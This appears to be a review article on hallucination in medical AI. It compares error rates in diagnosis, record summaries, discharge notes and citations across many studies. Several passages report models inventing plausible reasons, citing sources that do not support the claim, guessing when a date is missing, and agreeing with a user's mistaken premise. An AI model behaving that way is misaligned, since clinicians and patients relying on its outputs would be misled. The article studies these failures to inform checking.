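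The first group of errors supports the view that reading errors carry over into diagnosis. It also matches Yang and colleagues' finding that most of GPT-4o's wrong diagnoses came from ignored clues. The other two groups, which together make up most of GPT-5's errors, resemble Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer about the cough.

We can learn little about ordinary patients from these trap rates, because the team selected near-ties and then edited out the clues that would have settled them. The results do show a drawback of relying on typical patterns. A strong expectation of the usual disease protects the diagnosis from a misread clue when the patient is typical, but it overrides a clue that the model may have read correctly when the patient is unusual.

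### Why a model guesses

Kalai and colleagues give a more general reason to expect error rates to differ between diseases and dates. They prove that, under conditions that usually hold after the first stage of training, a model's error rate when writing statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of telling true statements from false ones. How often a model errs therefore depends on whether the facts follow a pattern it can learn. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows such patterns. Birthdays are harder because knowing a thousand of them doesn't help with the next, and each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones.

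A typical bleeding ulcer follows a pattern that a model can learn, as spelling does, whereas the day one man started taking ibuprofen is an arbitrary fact, like a birthday. The birthday result is about facts that a model has to remember from training, but the man's record states his starting date. The result therefore applies to a patient's record mainly when the date is missing or the model fails to find it.

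A model can also answer wrongly when the request contains the answer. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, and other models gave answers as high as 7.

Their point that the usual tests reward guessing also applies to a missing date, because answering "the record does not say" earns nothing. A small penalty for wrong answers doesn't necessarily change this. Under Med-HALT's scoring, a random guess among four options still earns about 0.06 points on average, which beats a blank if blanks earn nothing. In a clinic, a blank is better than a guess, because a doctor who sees a gap can look up the date but has little reason to check a plausible one.

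*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) gives two other explanations. The first is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucinations on every possible input. The proof applies to both diseases and dates, so it can't explain a difference between them. The second is that developers train models on human ratings, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This could matter when a doctor's question contains a mistake, such as "How soon after starting enalapril did the cough begin?" The paper also cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, which may indicate how unreliable a guess is.

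Anthropic's researchers found one such signal in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a set of "can't answer" features that are active by default. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the unfamiliar name left those features on and the model declined to answer. When they asked about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed the "can't answer" features and the model answered "Basketball". The researchers could make the model invent a sport for Batkin by artificially activating the familiar-name features.

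The model made a similar error without any interference. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. The familiar-name features were weakly active, so the model apparently answered because it recognised his name, even though it did not know any of his papers.

The same mechanism might make a model that has seen a lot about enalapril too ready to answer a question about one patient's enalapril, though nobody has shown that this happens. The tests with planted errors complicate the idea. Omar and colleagues invented laboratory tests with names that no model could have seen, which should have kept the "can't answer" features on, but the models often elaborated on them anyway. However, those models were different from the one Anthropic studied, and each invented name appeared in an otherwise familiar case. Anthropic's team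 also found that activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Jordan, so recognising names can only be part of the explanation.

### Errors in connecting facts

In the audit that Kim and colleagues added when they revised their paper, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to faulty causal or temporal reasoning.

This result changes the original argument. Kim and colleagues first blamed a weakness with exact details, but a model can make a causal error like the one about enalapril even when it gets every date right. Diagnosis depends on causal reasoning at least as much as building a timeline does, so if causal reasoning is the main weakness, there is no obvious reason for diagnosis to be the safer task.

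But "causal or temporal" is a broad category. In the first answer about the invented patient, the model put the abdominal pain before the ibuprofen. It may have copied the dates wrongly, or read them correctly and then mixed up the order of events. A physician who sees only the answer can't tell which happened, and would reasonably call it a temporal error either way.

Liao, Franco and colleagues (2026), in *Med-HEAL*, also concluded that the main problem lies in combining evidence. BioMistral-7B, a small model with extra training on medical papers, answered 962 questions about real patients' discharge summaries and got 63.8% right, as marked by GPT-4o. One of its errors was on a question about whether a patient's haemoglobin had improved between two dates. It gave both values correctly, 9.0 and 11.6, but said there had been no improvement.

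The team's main evidence is that accuracy fell as the number of discharge summaries rose. A simpler explanation is that the model had more summaries to read and had to get every one right. The last column shows the accuracy we would expect if combining summaries added no difficulty and the model had the same 74.1% chance of reading each one correctly as it had with a single summary.

| Discharge summaries supplied | Accuracy | Expected from reading errors alone |
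| --- | --- | --- |
| One | 74.1% | 74.1% |
| Two | 62.3% | 54.9% |
| Three | 38.9% | 40.7% |

The observed figures are close enough to the expected ones that they can be explained without a special weakness in combining evidence. The model may have beaten the estimate for two summaries because some questions probably didn't depend on both. BioMistral can also take in only about 4,000 tokens, roughly 3,000 words, and long discharge summaries can use up most of that. With three summaries, some of the evidence may not have fitted.

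Liao and colleagues' other evidence comes from GPT-4o, which sorted the 348 wrong answers into overlapping types. It labelled 98.0% as factual errors, 82.2% as incomplete reasoning and 5.2% as fabricated sources. The factual error label applies to nearly every wrong answer, so it does little to explain the causes. The incomplete reasoning figure supports the team's conclusion, but it depends on one language model correctly identifying why another went wrong. Medical students checked GPT-4o's marking of 100 answers as right or wrong, but not its explanations of the errors. Its marking agreed with their majority verdict on 94 of the answers.

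### Medical training and careful reading

Extra medical training does not seem to help. In Kim and colleagues' revised paper, the median general-purpose model gave hallucination-free answers 76.6% of the time, compared with only 51.3% for the median medically specialised model.

*Med-HEAL* shows the same pattern among small models. On the questions about discharge summaries, BioMistral scored 48.1%, while four general-purpose models of about the same size scored between 76.9% and 96.3%. These scores are corrected for GPT-4o's marking errors.

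One possible explanation for the enalapril case is that training on more medical text strengthens a model's associations between drugs, symptoms and diseases but doesn't teach it to check them against the patient's record. Liao and colleagues observed that BioMistral often failed to follow instructions to review its answers and produced unrelated biomedical facts, probably from its extra training.

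Another possible explanation is that developers often build specialised models on older and smaller general ones. BioMistral's short input limit, for example, comes from its base model, an early version of Mistral-7B. The clearest test would compare a specialised model with the exact model it was built on. Liao and colleagues did not include the original Mistral model, so their results can't separate the effects of medical training from those of an outdated base model.

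### Does reasoning step by step help?

If many errors come from ignoring the order of events, having the model write a timeline before it answers should help. Kim and colleagues' revised results support this, since asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of their comparisons.

Results on patients' records are less encouraging. Liao and colleagues tried two versions of step-by-step prompting, one that asked for the evidence first and one that asked for the conclusion first, and neither gave consistent gains across models. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* is a much broader study, covering 95 models and 87 tasks based on real clinical text in nine languages. It concludes that step-by-step reasoning may make models less reliable on such text, even though it makes their answers easier to interpret.

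The difference may be due to the type of text. In the first version of their paper, Kim and colleagues tested step-by-step reasoning on Med-HALT, which consists largely of short questions. Hospital records are long, fragmented and full of irrelevant detail. A model that reasons about a record has to restate parts of it, and each restatement can introduce a mistake that later steps build on. This may also partly explain why GPT-4's clinic notes got worse when Asgari and colleagues had it list the facts first.

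Liao and colleagues had more success with a method in which the model revises its own finished answer. The model looks for the most important error and, if it finds one, rewrites the answer using a good example from a similar case. It keeps the new version unless a final check finds more errors in it than in the old one. This raised the accuracy of a small DeepSeek model from 76.9% to 85.9%. Two other models gained 1.2 and 2.0 percentage points, and BioMistral did not improve significantly.

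Step-by-step reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer, even when the answer is right. Anthropic's researchers warn that written reasoning often misrepresents the process inside the model. In the cough case, a doctor might see a correct timeline in the answer and wrongly assume that the diagnosis below it fits.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can get a diagnosis right and then reverse it when the details of the case change. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max on altered versions of medical cases. When the alteration introduced a contradiction, GPT-5 reversed an originally correct judgement in 5 of 40 cases, while the other three models stayed correct. GPT-5 would have received full credit for all five cases on an ordinary accuracy test.

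Forty cases is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 27%. The weakness was also specific, since all four models had the same low rate of changed judgements, 5.1%, when probed on which problem was most urgent.

In an example from *Med-HEAL*, GPT-4o, acting as the judge, reached the right verdict for a bad reason. A patient's thigh bone had broken because of a drug, and surgeons had replaced the hip. BioMistral wrote that the patient had fallen and that surgeons had repaired the bone with a nail. GPT-4o correctly marked this as wrong, but its explanation did not mention the hip replacement. Instead, it wrote that the name of the drug was probably a misspelling and that surgeons typically treat such fractures with a nail. A count of correct verdicts would not reveal that this explanation relied on usual practice, by which BioMistral's false account of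 the operation was nearly right.

The same problem affects low hallucination rates in diagnosis, such as the 0% that Kim and colleagues found for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A model can produce a sound diagnosis because it read the whole record correctly, because other clues made up for one it misread, or because it remembered a published case. The hallucination rate is the same in all three situations unless the model writes down the misread clue and an annotator marks it.

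In the example with three clues, a correct diagnosis is weak evidence that the model read every clue correctly. The model reads all three correctly in 72.9% of cases and names the right disease in 97.2%, so it misreads a clue in a quarter of the cases it diagnoses correctly. Learning that the diagnosis is right should therefore raise a doctor's confidence that the model read all three clues correctly only from 73% to 75%.

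Even that small gain disappears for facts that play no part in the diagnosis. The invented patient's penicillin allergy has no bearing on whether he has an ulcer, so a model could miss the allergy, diagnose the ulcer correctly and then recommend amoxicillin, which is a penicillin.

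## Error rates when models summarise real hospital records

The low rate that Asgari and colleagues found in GPT-4's notes, 1.47% of sentences, came from transcripts of short mock consultations. Hospital records are much less tidy because they have many authors, who copy from each other, use different abbreviations and sometimes disagree. In a real record, the invented patient's aortic graft might appear only once, in a surgeon's letter from 2015, while his ibuprofen might stay on a medication list for weeks after a doctor has stopped it. If models make many more errors with records like this, extraction may be safer than diagnosis only when the source is short and clean.

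### What the 12% measures

In 2026, researchers at the New York health system Mount Sinai evaluated Epic IP Insights, a generative tool in the patient-records software its seven hospitals use. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), the tool wrote 706 summaries of 445 hospital encounters.

The 12% in the title is a share of individual facts, not of summaries. A program split 671 summaries into 40,452 single facts, checked each one, and flagged 11.79% of them. The average summary contained about 60 facts, of which about seven were flagged. If the errors were spread evenly, almost no summary would be free of them.

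The researchers developed this program on 30 other summaries and validated it on the remaining five, where it agreed with physicians on 286 of 295 facts (96.95%). High agreement is easy to reach because most facts in a summary are correct. If 12% of the facts in those five summaries were hallucinations, a program that never flagged anything would have agreed with the physicians 88% of the time. An error rate of 3% is also large compared with the 12% hallucination rate the program measured. If the five summaries were typical, the true rate would be about 9% if all nine disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all nine were missed hallucinations.

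Even 9% is far above Asgari and colleagues' 1.47%, and the gap is wider per fact, because their rate is per sentence and a sentence often states more than one fact. If each sentence in their notes contained two facts, their rate per fact would be about 0.7%, and the Mount Sinai rate would be 16 times as high instead of eight times. Strict checking could explain part of this gap. In Vachhani and colleagues' test, checking under strict instructions found nearly four times as many hallucinations as checking the same notes under lenient ones. That would still leave a fourfold difference, which might come from the records, the model or the way the tool selects its material.

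The selection of notes is a likely cause. On average, the tool used only 5.8% of the notes available for a patient, which Yesil Science calls cherry-picking. Hospital notes repeat each other, so that share can contain much more than 5.8% of the facts, but such a tool could easily miss a graft mentioned only in one old letter. Missing notes can also lead to false statements. For example, "no previous surgery" might be a fair reading of the selected notes but wrong about the patient.

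The tool was also inconsistent. When the researchers compared 385 summaries with regenerated versions, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning. Two summaries that select different facts can both be accurate, but a doctor who reads only one won't know what the other contained. In a survey, 45.9% of clinicians said they were comfortable relying on the output with little verification, which seems too trusting if a typical summary has seven doubtful facts.

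### Gaps in the source

Rates on real notes are sometimes lower. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had a June 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise 100 visits to an emergency department in San Francisco, each from one clinician's note of about 800 words. Physicians found hallucinations in 42% of the summaries and omissions in 47%. Inaccuracies, counted separately as statements that the note contradicted, appeared in 10%. A third of the summaries had no errors. GPT-3.5, an older model, hallucinated in 64% of its summaries.

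The 42% is a share of whole summaries, while Asgari and colleagues' rate is a share of sentences, so the two results are much closer than they look. If errors were independent, about 35% of their notes would have contained a hallucination. The emergency summaries had a median length of 235 words. If that is about 14 sentences, the 48 hallucinations in 100 summaries amount to 3.4% of sentences, a little over twice the rate for the mock consultations.

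In most of the 48 hallucinations, GPT-4 filled a gap in the notes. In 15 of them, it supplied words that the hospital had blanked out to protect patients' privacy. Another 27 concerned what should happen after the visit, such as a specialist appointment, a medication plan or a list of symptoms that should bring the patient back. Discharge summaries usually contain these things, but they were missing from the notes. GPT-4 was instructed not to add anything absent from the note, but it was also asked for a discharge summary and seems to have followed the usual form of one.

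The words were blanked out for the research, and a hospital would not censor its own notes. Without the blanks, between 27% and 33% of the summaries would contain a hallucination. The blanks also led to the most dangerous hallucination, in which GPT-4 wrote that a patient had vertigo "likely due to a stroke" when the diagnosis was migraine. A senior physician rated its potential for harm at 6 out of 7, compared with an average of 0.57 for all errors.

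Gaps caused similar problems in summaries of stroke treatment. In a thrombectomy, doctors thread a catheter into a blocked artery in the brain and pull out the clot, sometimes in several passes. Eminovic, Lindholz and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing performance of seven fine-tuned open-source large language models*, trained small open models on 1,900 German thrombectomy reports and tested them on another 100. The models received the detailed findings and had to write the short conclusion. Radiologists checked the conclusions from the four best models, versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, BioMistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. All four date from 2024 or earlier.

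The reports did not always say how many passes the doctors had made. Gemma gave a number in 56 of its summaries and was completely right in 23. Mistral gave a number in only 38 but was right in 29. Gemma got fewer right, apparently because it tried to work out numbers that the reports did not state.

These wrong numbers barely affect the study's hallucination rate. Across the four models, 82 pass counts were not completely right, though some of these were partly right or impossible to confirm. The team lists only six hallucinations involving passes. A stricter definition of hallucination would have produced a much higher rate than the published 23% to 25% of summaries.

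### Wrong sides, similar names and denials

Eminovic and colleagues reported 114 hallucinations in the thrombectomy summaries, of which 45% named the wrong side of the brain and 31% named the wrong vessel. But only 96 summaries contained a hallucination, and seven of those contained two, so the total should be nearer 103.

Eminovic and colleagues suggest two causes for these errors. Thrombectomy reports mention sides and vessels constantly, and the segments of the brain's arteries have short, similar names, such as M1, A1 and P2, which a model can easily combine wrongly. In one summary, Mistral described an A1 segment that was not in the report. Length can't explain the errors, because the reports fitted within the models' input limit.

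Repetition protects a diagnosis from a misread clue only if all the mentions agree. Frequent mentions of a side can cause errors because they may refer to different parts of the body. A report on a clot in the left side of the brain may also describe the healthy right side, or a catheter that entered through the right groin, and the model may pick the wrong side.

The overall hallucination rate also understates how often the models get the side of the body wrong, because more than a third of the summaries did not name a side and so could not get it wrong. Summaries that did name one were completely right only 70% to 79% of the time. Larger models would probably do better, but a surgeon or radiologist would need the side to be right nearly every time.

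Models also make negation errors, where one or two words reverse the meaning. In one of the thrombectomy reports, the patient had a small haemorrhage during the procedure that stopped by itself. None of the models mentioned it, and their summaries stated that there were no complications. Many conclusions in the training reports presumably included the same statement, so the models would have been likely to produce it whatever the findings were.

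GPT-4 made similar mistakes in the emergency summaries. It described a patient's negative HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements for people with dizziness, as positive. It also reported an abnormal pelvic scan as normal, and described a former drinker who had never smoked as a former smoker. In all three cases the note contained the correct information. The 100 summaries contained only ten such inaccuracies, so GPT-4 was much more likely to add information missing from the note than to contradict it.

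### Old information presented as current

A long record often contains several true answers to the same question. A patient may need two people's help to stand on the first day, one person's help a week later and none by the time he goes home. A model that picks the first answer copies the record correctly but still misinforms the reader.

In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, Nakano and Imura (2026) checked 11 discharge summaries drafted at a hospital in Kyoto by a commercial tool from Ubie, which does not disclose the underlying model. The tool extracted information from the hospital's records under nine headings, including the patient's illness, other conditions and physical function. They compared every statement with the record and found 19 hallucinations and one omission. Nine of the 11 drafts had at least one error.

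The Kyoto researchers used Asgari and colleagues' categories, so the two sets of results are easier to compare than most. The Kyoto drafts averaged 1.7 hallucinations each, about four times as many as the notes on mock consultations. Ten of the 19 hallucinations were major, which here means they could cause problems in managing the patient. Twelve were errors of context, mainly earlier measurements or levels of assistance presented as current. Six were fabrications, such as conditions the patient did not have, and five of those were major. None was a wrong negation, although that type was common in Asgari and colleagues' notes. The headings in the Kyoto drafts may explain this, because they cover diagnoses and measurements and leave little room for negative statements.

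Eleven drafts are too few to give a precise error rate, and the two raters were also the study's only authors. They suggest splitting the long prompt into simpler steps and checking the output between them. That might help with outdated values, but GPT-4's notes got much worse when Asgari and colleagues made it extract the facts first, so the checks would have to be reliable. With the tool, therapists took a median of 10 minutes to finish a summary, including corrections, compared with 23 minutes before.

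The Kyoto results support Kim and colleagues' original claim that models handle time poorly, but an older study seems to contradict it. In 2024, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and the company Mendel checked 50 medical summaries by GPT-4o. They found 327 inconsistencies about medical events, 114 cases of incorrect reasoning and only three errors of chronology, according to MedCity News' *How Often Do LLMs Hallucinate When Producing Medical Summaries?*. Llama-3 made one error of chronology in 50 summaries.

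Chronology may still be a weak point even though it accounts for fewer than 1% of errors, because that figure depends on what the model had to write and how the researchers labelled the errors. A general summary makes few claims about the order of events, whereas Kim and colleagues asked for a timeline, which consists almost entirely of such claims. An outdated blood pressure presented as current could also easily be labelled as an error about a medical event.

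The larger totals are hard to interpret. MedCity News reports 271 event inconsistencies for Llama-3 and TechTarget reports 18, though both report one chronological error. Clinical Trials Arena reports that 21 of GPT-4o's 50 summaries contained incorrect information and all 50 contained generalised information. The larger totals may therefore include many statements that were vague but not false.

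Models writing an ordinary summary rarely put events in the wrong order, but they can confuse outdated information with current information. The emergency summaries contain two more examples, in which GPT-4 reported an interim plan as the final one.

### Does a longer record mean more errors?

This table converts the published results into hallucinations per summary.

| Study | Source text | Model or tool | Published result | Hallucinations per summary |
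| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eminovic and colleagues | Findings from one thrombectomy report | Four small open models | 23–25% of summaries | 0.3 |
| Asgari and colleagues | Transcript of a mock consultation | GPT-4 | 1.47% of sentences | 0.4 |
| Williams and colleagues | One emergency note, about 800 words | GPT-4 | 42% of summaries | 0.5 |
| Nakano and Imura | Hospital record, for rehabilitation | Ubie, model undisclosed | 19 in 11 summaries | 1.7 |
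| Mount Sinai | Selected notes from a hospital encounter | Epic IP Insights | 11.79% of facts | 7.1 |
| Massachusetts and Mendel | Detailed medical notes | GPT-4o | 444 inconsistencies in 50 summaries | 8.9 |

The three shortest sources have the three lowest figures, as we would expect if long records cause errors. But the summaries also differ in length. GPT-4o's were 500 words long, and at that length the emergency summaries would have had about one hallucination each. The studies with the two highest figures also divided the text most finely or counted the most kinds of fault.

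None of these studies varied the length of the record while keeping everything else the same. Liao and colleagues came closest by giving BioMistral one, two or three discharge summaries, but three barely fit into the model's input.

Length causes omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (2026), ten physicians commented on 147 summaries of patients' charts. They noted 46 omissions and 27 problems with the limit on how much text the model could handle, but only five hallucinations. The paper cites evidence that clinical notes have grown 60% longer over the past decade, so this problem will get worse unless models' limits grow faster than the notes. Long texts can also cause trouble within the limit. Mistral and BioMistral both broke off mid-sentence when summarising a long thrombectomy report that fitted within it.

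The count of five hallucinations is probably too low. The physicians were giving feedback on a tool, not checking every fact, and a reader can't recognise a plausible invention without checking the chart. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes the same weakness in human review.

### How doctors' own summaries compare

Doctors also make mistakes when they summarise records, so a model's error rate means little unless it is compared with theirs. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison here, with 292 patients from a Dutch hospital. For each patient, two clinicians rated the doctor's summary and one by GPT-4o without knowing which was which. The median score for correctness was 5 out of 5 for both. The doctors' summaries were more complete and GPT-4o's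 were more concise.

The raters reported no hallucinations, but they could not see the patients' full records. They could notice contradictions or medically implausible statements, but not that a summary had changed a left-sided stroke to a right-sided one. The lack of reported hallucinations is therefore very weak evidence that the summaries matched the records.

But both raters said they would trust 95.5% of the doctors' summaries for routine use, compared with 85.3% of GPT-4o's. Both rejected nine of GPT-4o's summaries and none of the doctors'. Omissions may explain some of this difference, because GPT-4o's summaries averaged 124 words and the doctors' averaged 204. Mehri and colleagues also suggest that raters may have recognised the style of a language model and trusted those summaries less.

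Studies in which the reviewers looked for errors are less favourable to the models. *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) tested a tool on 100 admissions at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*, junior doctors edited a smaller share of the AI drafts than of the physician-written ones, but senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI drafts, though they also rated them as more complete. The hospital has since linked every fact in an AI summary to the note it came from.

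The gap was similar in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, an earlier study of notes that emergency doctors write when they pass a patient to colleagues. The doctors' notes received full marks for correctness in 136 of 150 ratings, and the model's notes in 98.

Hospitals are already moving to newer models. Bruce (2026) reports in *What CIOs need to trust ChatGPT's Epic integration* that ChatGPT for Healthcare now connects to Epic's record system. The most recent models in these comparisons are the November 2025 versions of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues used them to write ward round records for 256 patients with acute poisoning at a Chinese hospital. Three senior emergency physicians scored these records and the original ones without knowing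 who or what had written them. DeepSeek averaged 24.14 out of 25, the hospital's physicians 23.86 and GPT-5.1 23.30.

DeepSeek's highest score was 4.98 out of 5, for the differential diagnosis. It scored 4.90 for summarising the facts of the case, where the physicians scored 4.96. This slightly supports Kim and colleagues' view, and the comparison has the advantage of using the same model and patients for both tasks. But the scores measure quality, not hallucination rates, and a difference of 0.08 between scores so close to the maximum is weak evidence.

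The average potential for harm was low in all three groups and did not differ significantly, but records with a high potential for harm were significantly more common from both models than from the physicians. If anything, the scoring disadvantaged the physicians. The evaluators checked each record against the earlier notes given to the models, so anything a physician had learned at the bedside could count as a fabrication.

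## Why plausible clinical errors are hard to see

In a summary of a diabetic patient's record, GPT-4 correctly reported an increase in medication but gave a reason that wasn't in the record. It mentioned a "decision to escalate diabetes medication due to worsening control", and nothing about the phrase looks wrong. According to the record, the doctor had raised the dose of metformin because the patient had tolerated the lower one. Nobody had yet repeated the HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months.

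Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) report this error in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*. Seven general practitioners wrote 70 simulated records, each covering ten consultations over at least two years. GPT-4 and a doctor who had not written the record each summarised it in about 100 words. Three other doctors, who could see the full record, rated both summaries. One of these raters found the false reason by checking the record.

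Medical knowledge alone would not have exposed the error. A diabetes specialist who read only the summary might find the sentence more convincing than a layperson would, because worsening control is a standard reason to raise a dose. The sentence also implies a test result that does not exist, so the next doctor might add a second drug or fail to order the overdue test.

Going back to the record takes time. The doctors took a median of about seven minutes to read one, and a standard appointment in British general practice lasts ten. In their comments, the raters noted 11 inaccuracies in GPT-4's summaries and 12 in the doctors'. Both counts may be low because the raters were scoring overall quality rather than checking every statement.

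*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example from intensive care. A model wrote that doctors had intubated a man (put a tube into his airway) because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes show that they did it for a procedure and removed the tube soon afterwards. He did have septic shock, which is a common reason for intubation. In both examples the event is real and the model supplied the usual reason for it.

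### Two kinds of check

A reader can compare the output with the record or judge whether the interpretation makes medical sense, and each check finds errors that the other misses. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), a study of an advice tool in African primary care, has examples of both kinds of error. Evaluators found fabricated or inaccurate content in 50 of the tool's 1,469 responses (3.4%).

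One of the tool's responses included the claim that a patient had no signs of dehydration, although the clinical note did not mention hydration. Anyone who can read the note could catch that error. Another response flagged an oxygen saturation of 95% as abnormal. Comparing it with the note would not reveal the error, because the number is correct. To catch this error, the reader has to know that the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level, where healthy people have slightly lower oxygen levels.

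Some errors fall between the two. The tool expanded "FGC" in a note to "female genital circumcision", but the clinician meant "fair general condition". Even a reader who checked the note might not know which expansion was right.

| Reader | Comparing the output with the record | Judging the interpretation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patient | Can check events they remember, and plain statements if they have the record. Abbreviations and test results are harder. | Usually cannot, beyond noticing that an explanation doesn't fit their experience. |
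| Non-specialist clinician | Can do this with the record and enough time. | Can do this for common conditions, but may not know the rarer alternatives. |
| Specialist | Can do this, but has no advantage without the record. | Can usually do this within their own field. |

The patient may be the best person to catch the diabetes error, because they are likely to remember whether anyone took blood. They would be much less able to tell whether black stools come from a bleeding ulcer or something else.

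A specialist's judgement also depends on someone having checked the facts. Even a gastroenterologist who read only a summary that left out the invented patient's aortic graft would have no reason to suspect there was one. Trials also show that clinicians miss many of the errors they could in principle catch.

### Citations that do not support the claim

Citations should make medical claims easier to check, because a reader can compare a claim with its source even without knowing the field. *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) divides this checking into three steps. The physician confirms that the source exists and contains the claim, then decides whether the model interpreted it properly, and finally asks whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits the patient. Ashoo, an emergency physician, calls source verification straightforward and doubts that anyone has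 time for the final step.

Models have often cited sources that don't support their medical claims. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) describes a test of five models on 1,200 medical questions. Even for the best model, a version of GPT-4 that searched the web before answering, 30% of statements had no support in any source it cited, and nearly half of responses contained at least one such statement. For example, it recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for an older type of defibrillator but cited a source that covered only the newer type. It did worst on questions from a Reddit forum for the public, the people least able to judge the medicine. Its sources fully supported only 30% of those answers.

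Later models did not clearly improve when they had to cite from memory. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-5 answer 40 medical questions with citations in several formats. They discarded citations that matched no article in PubMed and checked the rest against the articles' titles and abstracts. In the five standard formats, 45% to 53% of GPT-5's remaining citations did not support the claim, compared with 43% to 56% of GPT-4o's. When the researchers asked for PubMed identification numbers instead, GPT-5's rate rose to 86%. For one claim about skin moisturisers, it gave the number of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

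Web search reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. According to Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (2026), researchers checked 8,050 references in cardiology reviews that three newer models had written with search switched on. The share with problems was 11.5% for GPT-5.5, 29.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 29.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Only 0.6% of these were pure fabrications. In 77% of the errors, a genuine PubMed number led to a different article, so a reader who only checks that the link works would find nothing wrong. Fabricated references can be just as hard to spot. Those described in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* were on topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers.

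An answer can be wrong even when its references are sound. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026), GPT-5 answered 203 orthopaedic exam questions and got 44 wrong. The researchers checked the references in those 44 answers and in 44 correct ones, and found fabricated or misrepresented references in half of the wrong answers and 16% of the correct ones. If the correct answers they checked were typical, an answer whose references were all sound would still have about a 14% chance of being wrong, compared with 22% for all the answers.

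A model can also reach the right conclusion without documented support. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, gave GPT-5, o3-mini and GPT-3.5 the reports of 97 clinical trials. The models judged how far each trial's methods might have biased its results and explained every judgement, but did not have to cite anything. A checker found support in the trial reports for only 60% to 65% of these judgements. GPT-5's overall verdicts always matched those of human reviewers on a simplified scale, but the checker found support for only about 63% of them.

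Some of the other 35% to 40% may still be correct. The checker, also GPT-5, received only five short passages from each report for each judgement, roughly 1,000 words in total. It found more support with five passages than with three or one, so it would probably have found still more with ten. Some correct judgements may also rest on what a report leaves out, which no passage can directly support. The support rate also depended on the model being tested, falling from 65.5% to 55.9% when the team reduced GPT-5's reasoning to a minimum.

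### A real finding that looked invented

A reader who can't see where a statement came from may also reject a true one. *When Clinical AI Hallucinates or Appears To* (Sun and Sun, 2026) describes three months in which a general practitioner in Shenzhen used an assistant built into his hospital's office software. The practitioner, who co-wrote the paper, had more than thirty years' experience.

One of his patients had either transverse myelitis, an inflammation of the spinal cord, or antiphospholipid syndrome, a clotting disorder. The assistant ranked the clotting disorder first, while the specialists favoured myelitis and treated the patient for it. After the doctor uploaded more records, the assistant justified its answer with a precise MRI finding, "T2 hyperintensity at T12-L1". He could not remember seeing this in any radiology report and took it for a hallucination. He eventually found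 similar wording in a neurologist's consultation note.

The assistant had combined several documents without showing which one each detail came from. Sun and Sun argue that this also makes a model's guesses look like recorded facts, which is more dangerous because the doctor then has no reason to look for a source. Omitting the sources also hides how strong the evidence is, since a remark in a consultation note carries less weight than a formal radiology report.

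Another of their cases involved a teenager with G6PD deficiency, an inherited condition in which certain drugs can destroy red blood cells. The assistant described the same drug as both "not recommended" and "generally safe". A patient could have spotted that contradiction without a record or medical training, but a consistent false answer would have been harder to catch.

Three cases from one doctor are too few to show how often any of this happens, but they show that checking takes time. The doctor traced the assistant's sources when he could have been working on the diagnosis. Sun and Sun recommend linking every important claim to a source labeled with its date and document type, and marking the model's own inferences as inferences.

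### How an automatic checker works

Software can do some of this tracing. *VeriFact*, a system from Stanford, checks text about a patient against that patient's record in three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims that each state one fact. GPT-4's phrase about diabetes would become "The doctor increased the medication" and "The reason was worsening control".
2. The system splits the record into facts in the same way and searches for those most relevant to each claim. In the best set-up it retrieved 50.
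3. A language model compares the claim with those facts and labels it supported, not supported or not addressed, with a short explanation.

Splitting matters because a single sentence can be partly true. In the diabetes example, the checker should support the increase and reject the reason. But splitting can introduce errors. One model-written summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and said they had shown no heart or lung problem and no infection around the eye. *VeriFact* turned part of this into the nonsensical claim that the heart ultrasound had shown no eye infection.

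Chung and colleagues tested the system on accounts of 100 patients' hospital stays, some written by doctors and some by a model. Three clinicians labelled each of 13,290 statements. This took 1,618 hours in all, or about two and a half minutes per judgement. At that rate, one clinician would need more than an hour to check a summary with 30 claims.

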